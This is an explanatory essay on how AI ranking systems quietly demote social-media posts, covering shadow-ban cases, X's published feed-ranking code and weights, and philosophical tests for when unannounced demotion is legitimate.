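# The legitimacy of quietly demoting speech when AI systems curate public discourse

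## Demotion, ranking and shadow bans

Besides removing some posts, social media platforms leave others online but show them to fewer people, a practice called demotion or downranking. AI models now do most of this, because the machine-learning systems that decide which posts people see and in what order, called *AI curators*, can also push a post down. A demoted author can still post, but their audience may shrink to a fraction of its former size, and often nobody tells them that this has happened or why.

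Nadja Glatt runs one of the largest Instagram accounts of Omas gegen Rechts ("Grandmas against the Right"), a German protest movement. According to *Im Schatten der Algorithmen* (2026), an article in the trade union magazine ver.di publik, the account was nearly invisible for nine months. Instagram told Glatt it was not showing the account to strangers because she had broken its community standards. She never learned which posts had broken them, and her repeated complaints went unanswered. She could see her reach fall and recover in waves, the first lasting six to eight weeks, but she could only guess whether the cause was posts against right-wing extremism, queer content, posts on abortion law, or swarms of hostile bots whose comments might make the account look like a rule-breaker. The article also describes such accounts vanishing from their followers' feeds, which a block on showing them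 to strangers would not explain.

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies the social effects of algorithms, told the magazine that it hears many such reports but has to treat them as anecdotal because platforms withhold the data needed to test them. Glatt's following grew from 30,500 to more than 116,000 after July 2024, partly because she asked followers to share and like her posts whenever her reach collapsed.

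*Ranking* is the ordering of posts for a particular viewer. *Demotion* lowers the reach of speech that stays available. A *shadow ban* is a demotion, or an outright hiding of posts, that the platform does not tell the affected user about. Glatt's case falls between open demotion and a shadow ban, since she knew of a restriction and the general reason for it but lacked the details she needed to dispute it. Most complaints about content moderation are about why a platform acted against one post and spared another. In the legal analysis *An end to shadow banning*, Leerssen (2023) argues that the special harm of secrecy is that people cannot tell which posts the platform acted against, which rules out almost any appeal or public protest.

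*Shadowbanning* (Risius and Blasiak, 2024) distinguishes four forms of the practice. The right-hand column below draws mainly on Leerssen's discussion of the traces that different sanctions leave.

| Form | What the platform does | What may give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost ban | Shows the content to nobody but its author | All engagement stops, and a second account finds nothing |
| Search ban | Drops the account or content from the platform's own search index | A direct search comes back empty |
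| Search suggestion ban | Stops proposing the account while someone types in the search box | Typing the name brings up no suggestion |
| Downtiering | Places content lower in feeds, replies or search results, or recommends it less | Reach falls, as it may for many other reasons |

X placed a search suggestion ban on Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic, in 2023 after Mekić criticised an EU proposal against child abuse material. Leerssen (2024) recounts in *The DSA's first shadow banning case* that other users told Mekić they had trouble finding the account. X replied a month later with a general statement of policy, and its lawyers confirmed the restriction only in January 2024. Anyone could check for this ban by typing Mekić's name into the search bar, but users cannot test for downtiering this way. Glatt's restriction, as Instagram described it to her, was downtiering.

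### How demotion became ordinary policy

Risius and Blasiak date the word "shadowbanning" to 2001. It first meant what they now call a ghost ban, in which a web forum hid a user's posts from everyone else. Large platforms adopted a broader practice in 2018. On 15 November that year, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, published *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement* (2018), a long note with a passage on *borderline content*, which comes close to breaking a platform's rules without breaking them. Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook's research suggested people engage more with content the closer it comes to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they do not like it.

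Zuckerberg argued that a stricter rule would leave authors with the same incentive to post close to the line, because the pattern "seems to exist no matter where we draw the lines". Facebook instead planned to train AI systems to recognise borderline content and to distribute a post less the closer it came to the line, so that provocative posts would no longer gain reach. The main targets were clickbait and misinformation, but Zuckerberg also mentioned revealing photos and offensive posts that fell short of the company's definition of hate speech. He wanted the same treatment for recommended groups and pages. Because none of this content broke a rule, Facebook planned to let users who wished to see it opt out of the demotion.

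The argument depends on the claim about engagement, for which Zuckerberg gave no figures. It also depends on authors being able to tell a penalty from an ordinary drop in engagement, because a penalty they can't recognize won't change what they write. The passage on borderline content includes no plan to notify them.

YouTube, Twitter (now X), LinkedIn and TikTok later announced similar policies, according to Risius and Blasiak's *What is shadowbanning*. In September 2021 Facebook collected its demotion rules in public Content Distribution Guidelines. New America's *Facebook Releases Information on Algorithmic Content Ranking, but More Transparency Is Needed* (2021) called them the first comprehensive set of ranking policies from any platform, but criticised Facebook for still not disclosing how its demotions affected the spread of harmful content. The current list, Meta's *Types of Content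 We Demote* (2025), covers content the company considers problematic or low-quality, and how far a post is demoted can depend on how often the poster has broken rules before. A public list doesn't tell authors whether a particular post was demoted, and *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026), a study of the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, reports that platforms typically still notify neither the author nor viewers.

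Executives defended the new demotion policy as milder than removal, saying it would slow falsehoods without censoring anyone. Leerssen doubts that it is milder, because although removal is severe, authors notice it and can fight it. When platforms reserve demotion for posts that break no rule, they apply the least visible sanction to the most debatable cases.

### Denying shadow bans, admitting reduced distribution

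In July 2018 Vice News reported that Twitter's search box was failing to suggest prominent Republicans, including the party's chair, Ronna McDaniel. A Twitter spokesman quoted by Fortune (2018) denied any shadow banning, but acknowledged that some accounts "are not automatically populating in our search box" and promised a fix. *Twitter and Shadow Banning* (mjtsai, 2018) reproduces a later statement by two Twitter executives, Vijaya Gadde and Kayvon Beykpour, who defined shadow banning as deliberately making content undiscoverable to everyone except its author, without the author's knowledge. Under that definition, they could write both "We do not shadow ban" and "We do rank tweets and search results". They also conceded that users might have to visit a profile to find the tweets of someone they followed.

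Twitter's denial and its admission can both be true, because the denial covers ghost bans and the admission allows for downtiering. As Leerssen points out, the two statements don't settle whether Twitter lowered the reach of particular accounts without telling their owners, which was the accusation. Instagram also officially denies shadow banning.

*Shadow banning*, a study of Latin American cases by Martínez Elebi and Cortés Roshdestvensky, lists "reduced distribution" and "visibility adjustments" among the phrases platforms prefer. In *Do Not Recommend*, Gillespie (2022) finds it telling that the industry has no settled term, since platforms benefit when these techniques attract less attention than removals. Anyone who wants a usable answer from a company would do better to avoid the disputed term "shadow ban" and ask whether it has applied any rule that lowers the reach of a particular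 account or post, and whether it told the owner.

### The baseline problem

Even a company willing to disclose demotions would need to know what counts as one. Whatever the AI curator ranks first pushes every other post down, so no post has a natural position to be demoted from. Leerssen collects the objections that follow from this. The legal scholar Rachel Griffin asked what level of algorithmic visibility anyone has a right to, and Gillespie asked what baseline a post's reduced visibility should be compared with. This matters in practice because EU law requires platforms to give users reasons for restricting a post's visibility but not for each ordinary ranking decision.

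Whether a platform has demoted a post depends on the comparison. In a hypothetical example, a six-hour-old post would come 31st in a follower's chronological feed, below thirty newer posts. The AI curator ranks it 4th because it predicts that the follower will probably comment on it. Then a clickbait classifier flags the post, the platform halves its score, and it falls to 15th. The platform has promoted the post by sixteen places relative to the chronological feed, but demoted it by eleven relative to the same ranker without the clickbait rule. Compared with posts that have the same predicted appeal and also triggered the classifier, the post has received no special treatment.

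Researchers often use the chronological feed as a baseline. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026), a simulation study, measures rankers against it as a minimal and widely adopted ordering. It is easy to reconstruct and suits questions about how ranking as a whole affects public debate. But it is a poor guide to whether a platform acted against someone, since ranking moves nearly every post above or below its chronological place.

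Users and outside researchers cannot see the scores, so they mostly have to compare similar posts, and the result depends on how similar those posts are. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, followed 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts. They found a large gap in reach between opposing sides when they pooled hourly view counts, but the gap disappeared when they compared account with account. The side that looked suppressed had larger accounts and, on Israel and Palestine, posted mostly in Arabic.

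Leerssen argues for the remaining baseline, the same ranker without the rule, and illustrates it with Facebook's published diagram of its feed. The system first gathers several hundred candidate posts, then gives each a relevance score based on predicted engagement. Finally, "integrity processes" check the posts against rules on matters such as spam and borderline content, and may cut their scores. On this view, a demotion is a cut made after scoring. The platform can say whether it made such a cut, but not exactly how much reach the author lost, because early reactions to a post influence its later ranking and nobody can rerun the post's history without the cut.

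This baseline serves only to establish that the platform applied a rule to a post. It treats predicted engagement as normal treatment, which few people would defend as a standard of fairness. Zuckerberg himself argued for demotion on the grounds that ranking by engagement places borderline content too high, and the invented post still ranked higher after its penalty than it would have in a chronological feed. Whether the author has a grievance is a separate question, and the other two comparisons may well be relevant to it.

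### Rule-based and learned demotion

Leerssen's proposal also helps to separate two sources of low reach. *Rule-based demotion* comes from a rule or classifier aimed at a kind of content or account. *Learned demotion* comes from what a ranking model has learned to predict, with no rule aimed at the content. Both may use machine learning, since a clickbait classifier usually learns from examples too, but with the classifier, someone at the platform decided that clickbait should reach fewer people. If a ranking model learns that people scroll past long captions, posts with long captions will reach fewer people even though nobody chose that result.

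Authors may be unable to tell which of the two has happened to them. Angelika Schoder's culture magazine musermeku had been on Instagram since 2015. Over some months in 2026, its posts and stories stopped reaching both followers and newcomers. In *Warum wir Instagram nicht mehr aktiv nutzen*, Schoder (2026) conceded that the audience's interests might have changed and that people now expect more than photographs. Instagram may not have applied any rule to the magazine. Yet the symptoms match Glatt's, and without the message from Instagram, Glatt would have had little to distinguish her case from Schoder's.

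Platforms can more easily give notice of a rule-based demotion because they can tell the author when a classifier flagged the post, under which rule, and that they cut its score as a result. The author can then object that the post is not clickbait, for example, and if a reviewer agrees, the platform can restore the score.

Learned demotion offers nothing comparable. The ranker scores each post separately for each viewer, so a notice could tell the author only that the model predicted a particular person would scroll past. The author cannot refute that prediction by pointing to the post, and a reviewer who sided with the author would have to retrain the model because there is no rule to lift. Any explanation therefore has to cover the system as a whole: which signals the ranker uses, how heavily it weights them, and when the weights changed. Leerssen recommends a public changelog, along with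 traffic data detailed enough for authors to see where their audience went.

Some decisions don't fit either description well. Facebook added an "Angry" reaction in 2016 and at first counted it as a stronger sign of engagement than a Like. The company later found that Angry reactions were associated with low-quality content and disinformation, and it cut their weight to zero. Facebook didn't use a classifier to judge individual posts or reduce their scores afterward, so the change wasn't demotion by Leerssen's test. But Facebook made it to slow the spread of a kind of content, and any accurate report that angered readers would have lost the same boost.

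Leerssen would still count only cuts made after scoring as demotion. Changing the weights used in scoring cannot easily single out a target, whereas a later cut can fall on one topic or one person and so carries a greater risk of censorship. Leerssen also acknowledges that if platforms must explain only these later cuts, they have a reason to move their most controversial measures into the relevance score.

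## How an AI curator lowers a post's reach

X's published code shows that a platform can lower a post's reach either within the relevance score or after scoring. X is the only major social network to have opened parts of its recommendation system, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). It released the code behind its default "For You" feed on 20 January 2026, and its owner, Elon Musk, promised an update every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). X released a larger version on 15 May, but neither version included the weights that the live system gives to likes, replies and reports. X added those weights and its filtering rules on 13 August, in a release that made the code 10 to 15 times larger, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and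 Filtering Algorithms*.

Nobody outside X can confirm that the live feed runs exactly this code, and the company keeps changing the settings. The releases are still the best available account of how a large feed works.

### Finding and labelling posts

In a hypothetical case, a local journalist posts on X about a plan to close a hospital and links to the full article. When someone opens the For You feed, X gathers a few thousand candidate posts for that person, and the journalist's post first has to be among them.

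A component called Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the person follows. Phoenix, X's main recommendation model, searches posts from everyone else. *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), a walkthrough of the May code, explains how this search works. One neural network turns the person's recent activity into a list of numbers, and another turns each post into a list of the same length. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results, and keeps the posts with the highest totals. If the hospital post isn't among them, it gets no ranking score for that person. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reports that Phoenix narrows millions of posts to a small selection at this stage.

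X also discards duplicates, posts the viewer has already seen, and posts that contain words or come from accounts the viewer has muted. These filters mostly carry out the viewer's wishes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the August code, describes an exception, a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections that keeps certain posts out of recommendations to comply with electoral law.

Phoenix estimates what a viewer will do with a post. A separate service, Grox, examines the post itself, using Grok, the company's language model, to detect spam and safety violations and identify the topic. X can then attach a *visibility label*, an internal mark on a post or account that limits where it appears.

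The system checks these labels after ranking. It selects the 50 highest-scoring posts but shows only 35, to have spares if the visibility rules remove some. A rule can let a post through, put it behind a warning that the viewer can tap past, or drop it. X runs 26 more checks when the viewer does not follow the author. Labels for spam, malicious links and some sexual content, for example, can hide a post from these viewers while followers still see it. As Antipov points out, the author still sees the post on their profile and hears from regular readers, but new readers stop arriving. Instagram described much the same restriction to Nadja Glatt.

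Some of the stricter checks use "high recall" classifiers, which X has tuned to catch as much spam as possible, even though this causes more false alarms. A classifier gives each post a score, and X labels posts that score above a threshold it sets. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 posts are spam. A high threshold might catch 60 of them and 20 harmless posts, while a lower one might catch 95 but also 400 harmless posts. The hospital post could stop reaching strangers because an engineer lowered the threshold, even though neither the post nor the written rule had changed. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* defends the stricter treatment on the grounds that a false alarm matters less when the viewer never asked for the post. That is reasonable from the viewer's side, but journalists with few followers depend on strangers for most of their potential audience.

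### The score

For each remaining candidate, Phoenix reads the viewer's recent actions and predicts how likely that viewer is to like the post, reply to it, report it and so on. The August code contains about sixty such predictions. X multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results, and then applies multipliers:

score = m × (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ)

Here *p* is the predicted probability that this viewer takes a given action, *w* is the weight X has set for that action, and *m* is all the multipliers combined. A few predictions are amounts instead of probabilities, such as how many seconds the viewer will spend on the post.

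The table shows this calculation for the hospital post and one of the journalist's followers. The weights are the August ones listed in Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), and the probabilities are invented.

| Action | Invented probability | August weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.0500 |
| Reply | 0.02 | 5 | 0.1000 |
| Repost | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0100 |
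| Copy the post's link | 0.002 | 20 | 0.0400 |
| Tap "not interested" | 0.0005 | −43.2 | −0.0216 |
| Report | 0.00005 | −234 | −0.0117 |
| **Sum** | | | **0.1667** |

Suppose the nine best posts for this follower score 0.21, 0.18, 0.167, 0.15, 0.13, 0.12, 0.10, 0.09 and 0.07. The hospital post comes third. If X applies a multiplier of 0.5, its score falls to 0.083 and it drops to eighth place. On a phone that shows three or four posts at a time, the follower now has to scroll to find it. How far a post falls depends on the other posts' scores. If the fourth-best post had scored only 0.08, the hospital post would have stayed third even with its score halved.

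The post can also end up eighth without any multiplier. If Phoenix predicts a 0.33% chance of a reply instead of 2%, the score again falls to 0.083. If it predicts a 1 in 400 chance of a "not interested" tap instead of 1 in 2,000, the score falls to 0.080. The follower and an outside researcher would see the same feed in all three cases.

The large negative weight for reports, −234, applies to the probability that a particular viewer will report the post, which is on average more than a thousand times smaller than the probability of a like. X's engineers added this explanation to the code on 14 August, according to Antipov, after a claim spread that month that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). With those average probabilities, the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds.

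Mass reporting therefore can't subtract a fixed amount from a post's score. Social Media Today concluded that such penalties affect only the viewer in question. Antipov's summary of the comments in X's code describes a somewhat wider effect, in which a report mainly influences recommendations to people who behave like the person reporting, and counts only if that person saw the post in the home feed. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that coordinated reports could still affect moderation or model training, which are outside this formula.

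### Adjustments after the sum

Before applying any multiplier, X compresses the scores of posts whose predicted negative reactions outweigh the positive ones. The compressed scores fall in a narrow band just above zero, below those of all other posts. Without this step, a multiplier of 0.5 would raise such a post's score, because half of a negative number is closer to zero.

Posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow then keep 75% of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the viewer does follow. When several posts by one author compete for the same feed, the first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a minimum of 25%. If a journalist posts four updates about the hospital within an hour, three of them therefore get reduced scores in any feed where all four compete.

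X also raises some posts, which pushes others down. When author and viewer follow each other, the weight for a reply to an original post rises from 5 to 20. If the chance of a reply is 2%, this adds 0.30 to the post's score, more than the hospital post's entire score. X can also move a little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers up to about 15th or 16th place. In a last step, X adjusts the ranking for variety, so the hospital post may lose its place if a very similar post scores higher.

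Leerssen's test, which treats a cut made after scoring as a demotion, needs some refinement. Taken literally, it would mean that X demotes nearly every post it shows to people who don't follow the author, because X applies a 75% multiplier to the scores of those posts. People who complain of demotion usually mean measures like a spam label, which singles out a kind of content, not a multiplier that applies regardless of a post's subject or author.

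### Labels leave a record, but scores may not

A label has a name and stays attached to a post or an account, where X can look it up later. X is testing a tool that lets some users download a summary of the labels it has applied to them. Some labels last for a fixed time. For example, those for gibberish and "llm slop", X's name for low-quality AI-written replies, last 30 days.

Each score applies to one post, for one viewer, at one moment. The August code stores up to 750 scored candidates for 180 seconds, in case the viewer refreshes the feed, and then calculates new scores. Unless X keeps longer logs elsewhere, nobody can find out a month later why the hospital post came eighth for a particular reader that morning.

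Some decisions produce both a label and a score. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026) traces how X handles coordinated reply spam. A language model, whose prompts X has withheld, flags suspicious replies. Fixed checks then discard some detections, for instance when the person who started the thread has already answered the account. If a detection passes these checks, X sets the reply's score to 0.0 and attaches a label named RiskyHighVizReply. The label links the loss of reach to a specific classifier, which a score of zero alone would not do.

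In its early December 2026 release, X connected the score itself to labels for posts that press people to reply, share or click. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, quotes X's description of the reply label: "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post in the Home timeline." If the hospital post got this label, perhaps because it ended with "What do you think?", it would lose 0.10 and fall to ninth place, one place lower than with the 0.5 multiplier. The public code omits the final switch for this measure, so Mick could not confirm that it is live, though he thinks it probably is.

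Leerssen worried about this kind of move into the relevance score. X's new labels target a kind of content, but a regulator who counted only cuts made after the score is calculated would miss them. The labels still leave a record. X could have lowered the reach of such posts to a similar degree without creating any label by training Phoenix to predict fewer replies to them.

### Posts with links

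The link in the journalist's post could reduce its readership even if X had no rule against links. PPC Land's *How X's algorithm silently kills your links without explicitly penalizing them* (2026) found that the January model predicted 19 kinds of engagement, none of which was a click on an external link. Arguing in the replies added to the post's score, but opening the article and reading it for ten minutes did not. If people who follow a link are less likely to reply or repost, posts with links will rank lower. The 22 signals listed in *X For You Feed Algorithm* for the May version don't include link clicks either.

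PPC Land called this "indirect censorship". The code supports only the weaker claim that the model did not count link clicks as a sign of interest in a post. It does not show whether X left them out to reduce the reach of posts with links, or how much reach those posts lost. Measuring the loss would require comparing similar posts with and without links.

The August release changed this by adding a prediction that the reader will open a link, with a weight of 0.2. Even a reader who is certain to open the article therefore adds only 0.2 to the post's score, the same as a 4% chance of a reply, a 1% chance that the reader copies the post's link, or fifty seconds spent looking at the post at 0.004 per second. A post whose value lies mostly in the linked article can still rank below one that keeps people on X. But X also gives lower weights to common actions, which need less amplification, so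 the low weight doesn't prove that X is hostile to links.

By December the code also contained an explicit penalty, which X has switched off. Mick found that it would apply a 70% cut to strangers' posts that attract far more link clicks than usual, or more than 7 reposts per 100 likes. If X turned the penalty on, it could demote popular links on top of any demotion the model has learned.

### Explaining a fall in 2023 and now

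Twitter had already published an earlier version of its recommendation code in 2023. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* lists its weights as 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with. A report counted for about −369, according to *X just open sourced its algorithm*. The 2023 formula multiplied these weights by predicted probabilities, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explains, and today's AI-based system does the same. The company still sets the weights by hand, and in August 2026 a like still counted for 0.5.

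The old ranker based its predictions on hundreds of features that engineers had designed. X writes of the new system, "We have eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". The claim about heuristics is hard to reconcile with the multipliers, boosts and visibility rules in the August code. The claim about hand-engineered features matters more for explanations, because in the May code Phoenix represents each user, post and author by lists of numbers that it learned in training, and nobody has given these numbers a meaning.

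In 2023 a Twitter engineer could name the features behind a prediction, although a learned model combined them and outsiders never saw that model. Today, if the scores were saved, an X engineer could tell the journalist that the post ranked lower because Phoenix predicted few replies, but couldn't name a feature that explained the prediction. Because the author is one of the inputs, Phoenix could also learn to predict little engagement for a particular account's posts. That would work much like a penalty on the account, though no one at X would have decided to impose one.

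X could investigate such a case by changing one input to Phoenix, such as the author, and measuring how the prediction changes. This works because Phoenix scores each post independently of the other candidates. Outsiders can't run this test on the real system. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told TechCrunch that people can run the ranker themselves. But Onyx Digital Intelligence notes that X released only a small demonstration model of about three gigabytes and that the live feed uses a larger one.

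X's published weights can explain why a post fell only if they were in force at the time. The weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in December. Mick reads the latest change as a heavier penalty. But the weight of a like has also risen since August, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty has shrunk from 86 likes to 79. Relative to copying a link, whose weight is still 20, it has grown by more than a quarter. The order of posts depends on the ratios between weights, so X would need to keep a record of the full set in force at the time to explain why a post fell.

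## Tests for judging an unannounced demotion

A complete record of X's weights and labels could explain why the hospital post fell, but it would not settle whether X was entitled to push it down. Some writers see nothing wrong with demotion, while others object to the secrecy, to the power behind it, or to what viewers lose.

### The claim to an audience

The slogan for the most permissive view comes from the title of a 2018 essay by DiResta, who studies online influence campaigns, *Free Speech Is Not the Same As Free Reach*. On this view, freedom of speech protects a person's right to say something, and a demoted author has still said it. A feed that shows 35 posts out of a few thousand candidates has to leave out nearly all of them, and giving one author a right to a place would take that place from someone else.

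American platforms also argue that their moderation is a form of expression. *First Amendment Governance* recounts that in Moody v. NetChoice (2024), they objected on this ground to state laws that dictated their moderation policies. The Supreme Court decided the case on a narrower point, the standard for challenging an entire law at once. Even a clear win for the platforms would not have settled the ethical question, since a company can be legally free to treat people unfairly.

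In *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*, the philosopher Seth Lazar accepts part of DiResta's view. A state can take a speaker's property or liberty, while a platform can take away only the audience it supplies, and a claim to someone's help is usually weaker than a claim to be left alone. But Lazar compares the chance to reach an audience with the chance to get a job. Nobody is owed a particular job, yet applicants can object if an employer rejects them for something irrelevant to the work. Someone who has built a following within the rules also has a legitimate interest in keeping it. On this account, an author has no claim to 10,000 views for a post, but can object if the platform halves its reach because the post criticised the platform's owner.

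Riemer and Peter, at the University of Sydney, go further and argue that control over reach interferes with free speech even when every post stays up. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci similarly argues, in Longreads' (2018) summary, that the most effective censorship now works on trust and attention. Tufekci's examples are harassment campaigns, not demotion by a platform, but they show how a person can be silenced even when none of their posts are removed.

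### Demotion as a milder remedy

*Content Moderation Remedies* (Goldman, 2021) describes dozens of measures that internet services have used and argues for considering options beyond removing a post or leaving it alone. Demotion lets a platform limit the possible harm from a doubtful post while anyone who looks for the post can still read it.

Lazar describes a kind of harm to which demotion is better suited than punishment. A man is trapped in a tank and will drown if it holds more than 700 litres. A thousand people each pour in one litre. Online pile-ons can work the same way, when each mocking reply is trivial but the target receives thousands. Banning everyone who took part would be disproportionate to what each person did. Demoting the replies stops them from adding up, and the platform has a duty to do this because its own design brought the replies together.

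A demotion's severity depends on how much it cuts reach and how long it lasts. Suppose an author posts once a day and each post reaches 1,000 people. The author loses 1,000 views if the platform removes one post, but 27,000 if it cuts their reach by 30% for 90 days. If the platform never says which post caused the cut, the author can't end it by deleting that post.

Platforms also have their own reasons to prefer demotion. Gillespie, who spoke informally with a dozen or more platform employees, heard that it carries less political risk than removal. He adds that platforms can keep earning money from users who seek the content out, and can act against posts they "know" are bad even when they struggle to say why. But a platform that can't say what is wrong with a post can't show that demotion is a proportionate penalty. It would also need to know how much reach authors lose, how much harm viewers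 avoid, and how often the system demotes the wrong post.

### Secrecy as the wrong

A 2018 change at YouTube supports Leerssen's argument that people cannot contest a demotion they don't know about. YouTube can exclude a video from its advertising revenue scheme, but creators used to see only their total earnings and could seldom tell which videos it had excluded. When YouTube began showing the status of each video, creators found what they saw as inconsistency and discrimination. Some criticised YouTube in public, and others moved to rival platforms or asked their audiences for donations. The disclosure gave creators specific decisions to contest, though it didn't make those decisions fairer.

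Defenders of secrecy reply that notices also help spammers learn how to evade detection. Even an announced demotion can be unjust, as it would be if a platform told every critic of its owner that it had halved their reach. The injustice in that case wouldn't come from secrecy, which mainly makes other wrongs harder to find and correct.

Leerssen suggests separating notice from explanation and appeal. Even where a full explanation would be too burdensome or reveal too much, just telling an author about a demotion would let them ask questions, seek help or go to the press.

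### The publicity principle and spam

Immanuel Kant argued in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with being made public. Philosophers call this the publicity principle. By this test, a demotion rule is suspect if it works only while hidden.

Suppose a platform demotes posts that beg for replies. If it publishes the rule, some authors will stop begging, as the platform wanted. A platform that demotes posts criticising its largest advertiser could not publish that rule without an outcry, and would probably have to drop it.

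Spam filtering is less of a counterexample than it looks, because a platform can publish its rule while keeping its method of detection secret. It can say openly that it hides unsolicited bulk advertising and that it won't disclose the signals its filter uses. If it disclosed them, spammers would write around them and the filter would stop working. Most users would accept both the rule and the secrecy, and hardly anyone thinks spam filters are unjust. Publishing the advertiser rule, by contrast, would defeat it because people would rightly object.

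Platforms can apply the argument that secrecy prevents evasion too broadly, since they decide for themselves what counts as evasion. A useful test is whether someone who knew the rule could get past the detector and still do the harm. A spammer can do this by swapping one letter in a flagged phrase, so the platform has a good reason to keep that rule secret. It has no such reason with a clickbait rule if a headline writer who learns of it responds by putting the main fact in the headline, because the result is no longer clickbait.

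Leerssen finds it sensible that EU law lets platforms skip the notice for deceptive bulk advertising, because spammers are persistent and well funded, and the public gains little from hearing their appeals. The exception does not cover political spam. Leerssen would also consider how serious the rule is, so a rule against cyberstalking might justify more secrecy than one against conspiracy theories.

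Spam filters still catch harmless posts. In the earlier example, the lower threshold caught 95 spam posts and 400 harmless ones. The people who wrote those 400 posts can't report a mistake they don't know about, so if the platform doesn't notify them, someone else has to count the errors.

### Power over public attention

A platform could publish sensible rules and notify everyone it demotes, yet still hold power that nobody gave it. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, observes that a platform's choices across all posts can determine how well public debate works, even if promoting or demoting one person's posts may matter little. Such power should be used for a good purpose, through fair procedures, and by someone with the right to exercise it.

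Lazar illustrates this with a town that appoints 100 litter constables by a secret lottery and keeps no record of who they are. A stranger claiming to be a constable orders a resident to pick up some rubbish. The order may be reasonable and the stranger may be telling the truth, but the resident can't check the stranger's claim. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give its constables any authority.

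Lazar derives from this a publicity requirement stricter than Kant's test, which requires only that a rule could survive publication. Under Lazar's requirement, reasonably competent citizens must be able to find out whether those who govern them are doing so legitimately. Those who govern owe this explanation to the whole community, including people whose posts the platform never acted on. When individual decisions matter little but their combined effect matters a great deal, explaining the system is more urgent than explaining each decision.

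A simulation shows how decisions that look harmless individually can add up. In *Shaping Opinions in Social Networks with Shadow Banning*, Yen-Shao Chen and Tauhid Zaman (2024) represented each simulated user's opinion as a number that can shift in response to the opinions of people whose posts the user sees. The platform controls how much content gets through, and an optimisation procedure chooses the restrictions that move opinions towards a target. Using the structure of real social networks, Chen and Zaman found that these restrictions could shift opinion in a chosen direction and raise or lower polarisation. They also found that a policy designed to push opinion one way could appear neutral.

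A much smaller invented example shows how that can happen. Four people hold opinions of 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a left-to-right scale. The two on the left follow each other, and so do the two on the right. Each time they read each other's posts, they move a tenth of the way towards the other person's view. Left alone, the pairs settle at 3 and 7, and the average stays at 5. Suppose the platform instead hides the first person's posts from the person at 4, and the third person's posts from the person at 8. The people at 4 and 8 then stay where they are, and the other two drift towards them. The average rises from 5 to 6, although the platform has restricted one account on each side.

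An auditor who only counted restricted accounts on the left and right would find nothing wrong. But the simulation is not evidence that any platform has done this or that it would work on real people. Its result depends on an assumed rule for how posts change minds. Real users also hear from friends and other media, and some ignore or react against posts they disagree with. A platform would also need good estimates of what its users think.

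Lazar largely agrees with the objection that somebody has to rank posts and that governments might do it worse, describing states as both the biggest threats to fair public communication and its main guarantors. Lazar would prefer elected governments to set platforms a broad mandate but stay out of daily decisions. Users' consent in joining a platform is not enough to make its ranking legitimate, because people who refuse to join lose access to the network and are still affected by its influence on public debate.

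Disclosure could also leave the public dependent on experts. *Beyond transparency*, a paper on governments' use of algorithms, argues that explaining these systems can have this effect. If only a few specialists can interpret a platform's data, they need to publish findings that other citizens can follow and question.

### What viewers can ask for

The follower who never saw the hospital post also lost something. In *Listeners' Choices*, Grimmelmann (2019) treats speech as a matching problem in which speakers and listeners choose each other. When some people want to hear a speaker and others do not, American free speech law favors those who want to listen.

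*Respecting Listeners' Autonomy* recounts the founding case, Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), in which the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a federal law on foreign mail. The law made the Post Office hold mail that officials classed as "communist political propaganda" unless the addressee asked for it in writing. The ruling binds governments, not companies, and anyone can open a demoted post without a written request. But the Post Office told addressees that it was holding their mail, while people viewing a feed usually don't know that a post is missing.

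Viewers also have an interest in not seeing abuse. Lazar points out that if a platform leaves viewers to block abusers one at a time, the work falls on the people under attack. Concern for viewers therefore supports some demotion as well as openness about it.

A platform can describe the kinds of posts it holds back and offer viewers a choice. It couldn't tell them about every post it left out, and a list of hidden insults would defeat the purpose of hiding them. In July 2021 Instagram let users allow sensitive content in its recommendations, limit it, or limit it even more. "Limit" was the default, which, as Gillespie notes, revealed that Instagram was already reducing such content. Instagram didn't immediately explain what counted as sensitive, so at first users had to choose a setting without knowing what it would hide.

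### Seven tests

These positions support seven tests for an unannounced demotion.

| Test | Question to ask | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| A rule stated in advance | Could the author have read the rule before posting? | Lazar: people with power must keep to publicly known limits |
| A reason | Could the platform tell this author what in the post broke the rule? | The publicity principle; the case against secrecy |
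| Evidence | Does the demotion reduce the harm, and how many harmless posts does it hit? | Goldman's case for milder remedies; viewers' interest in protection |
| Like cases treated alike | Would the same post by someone else lose the same reach? | The comparison with jobs, which answers DiResta |
| Notice | Does the author learn of the demotion, and do viewers know what kinds of posts are held back? | Leerssen and Gillespie on secrecy; viewers' interest in knowing |
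| Review | Can the author reach someone who is able to reverse the decision? | Leerssen on contesting decisions |
| A check by outsiders | Can people independent of the platform test what its demotions add up to? | Lazar on unaccountable power; Chen and Zaman's simulation |

DiResta's view limits what the tests can demand: none of them entitles an author to a minimum number of views.

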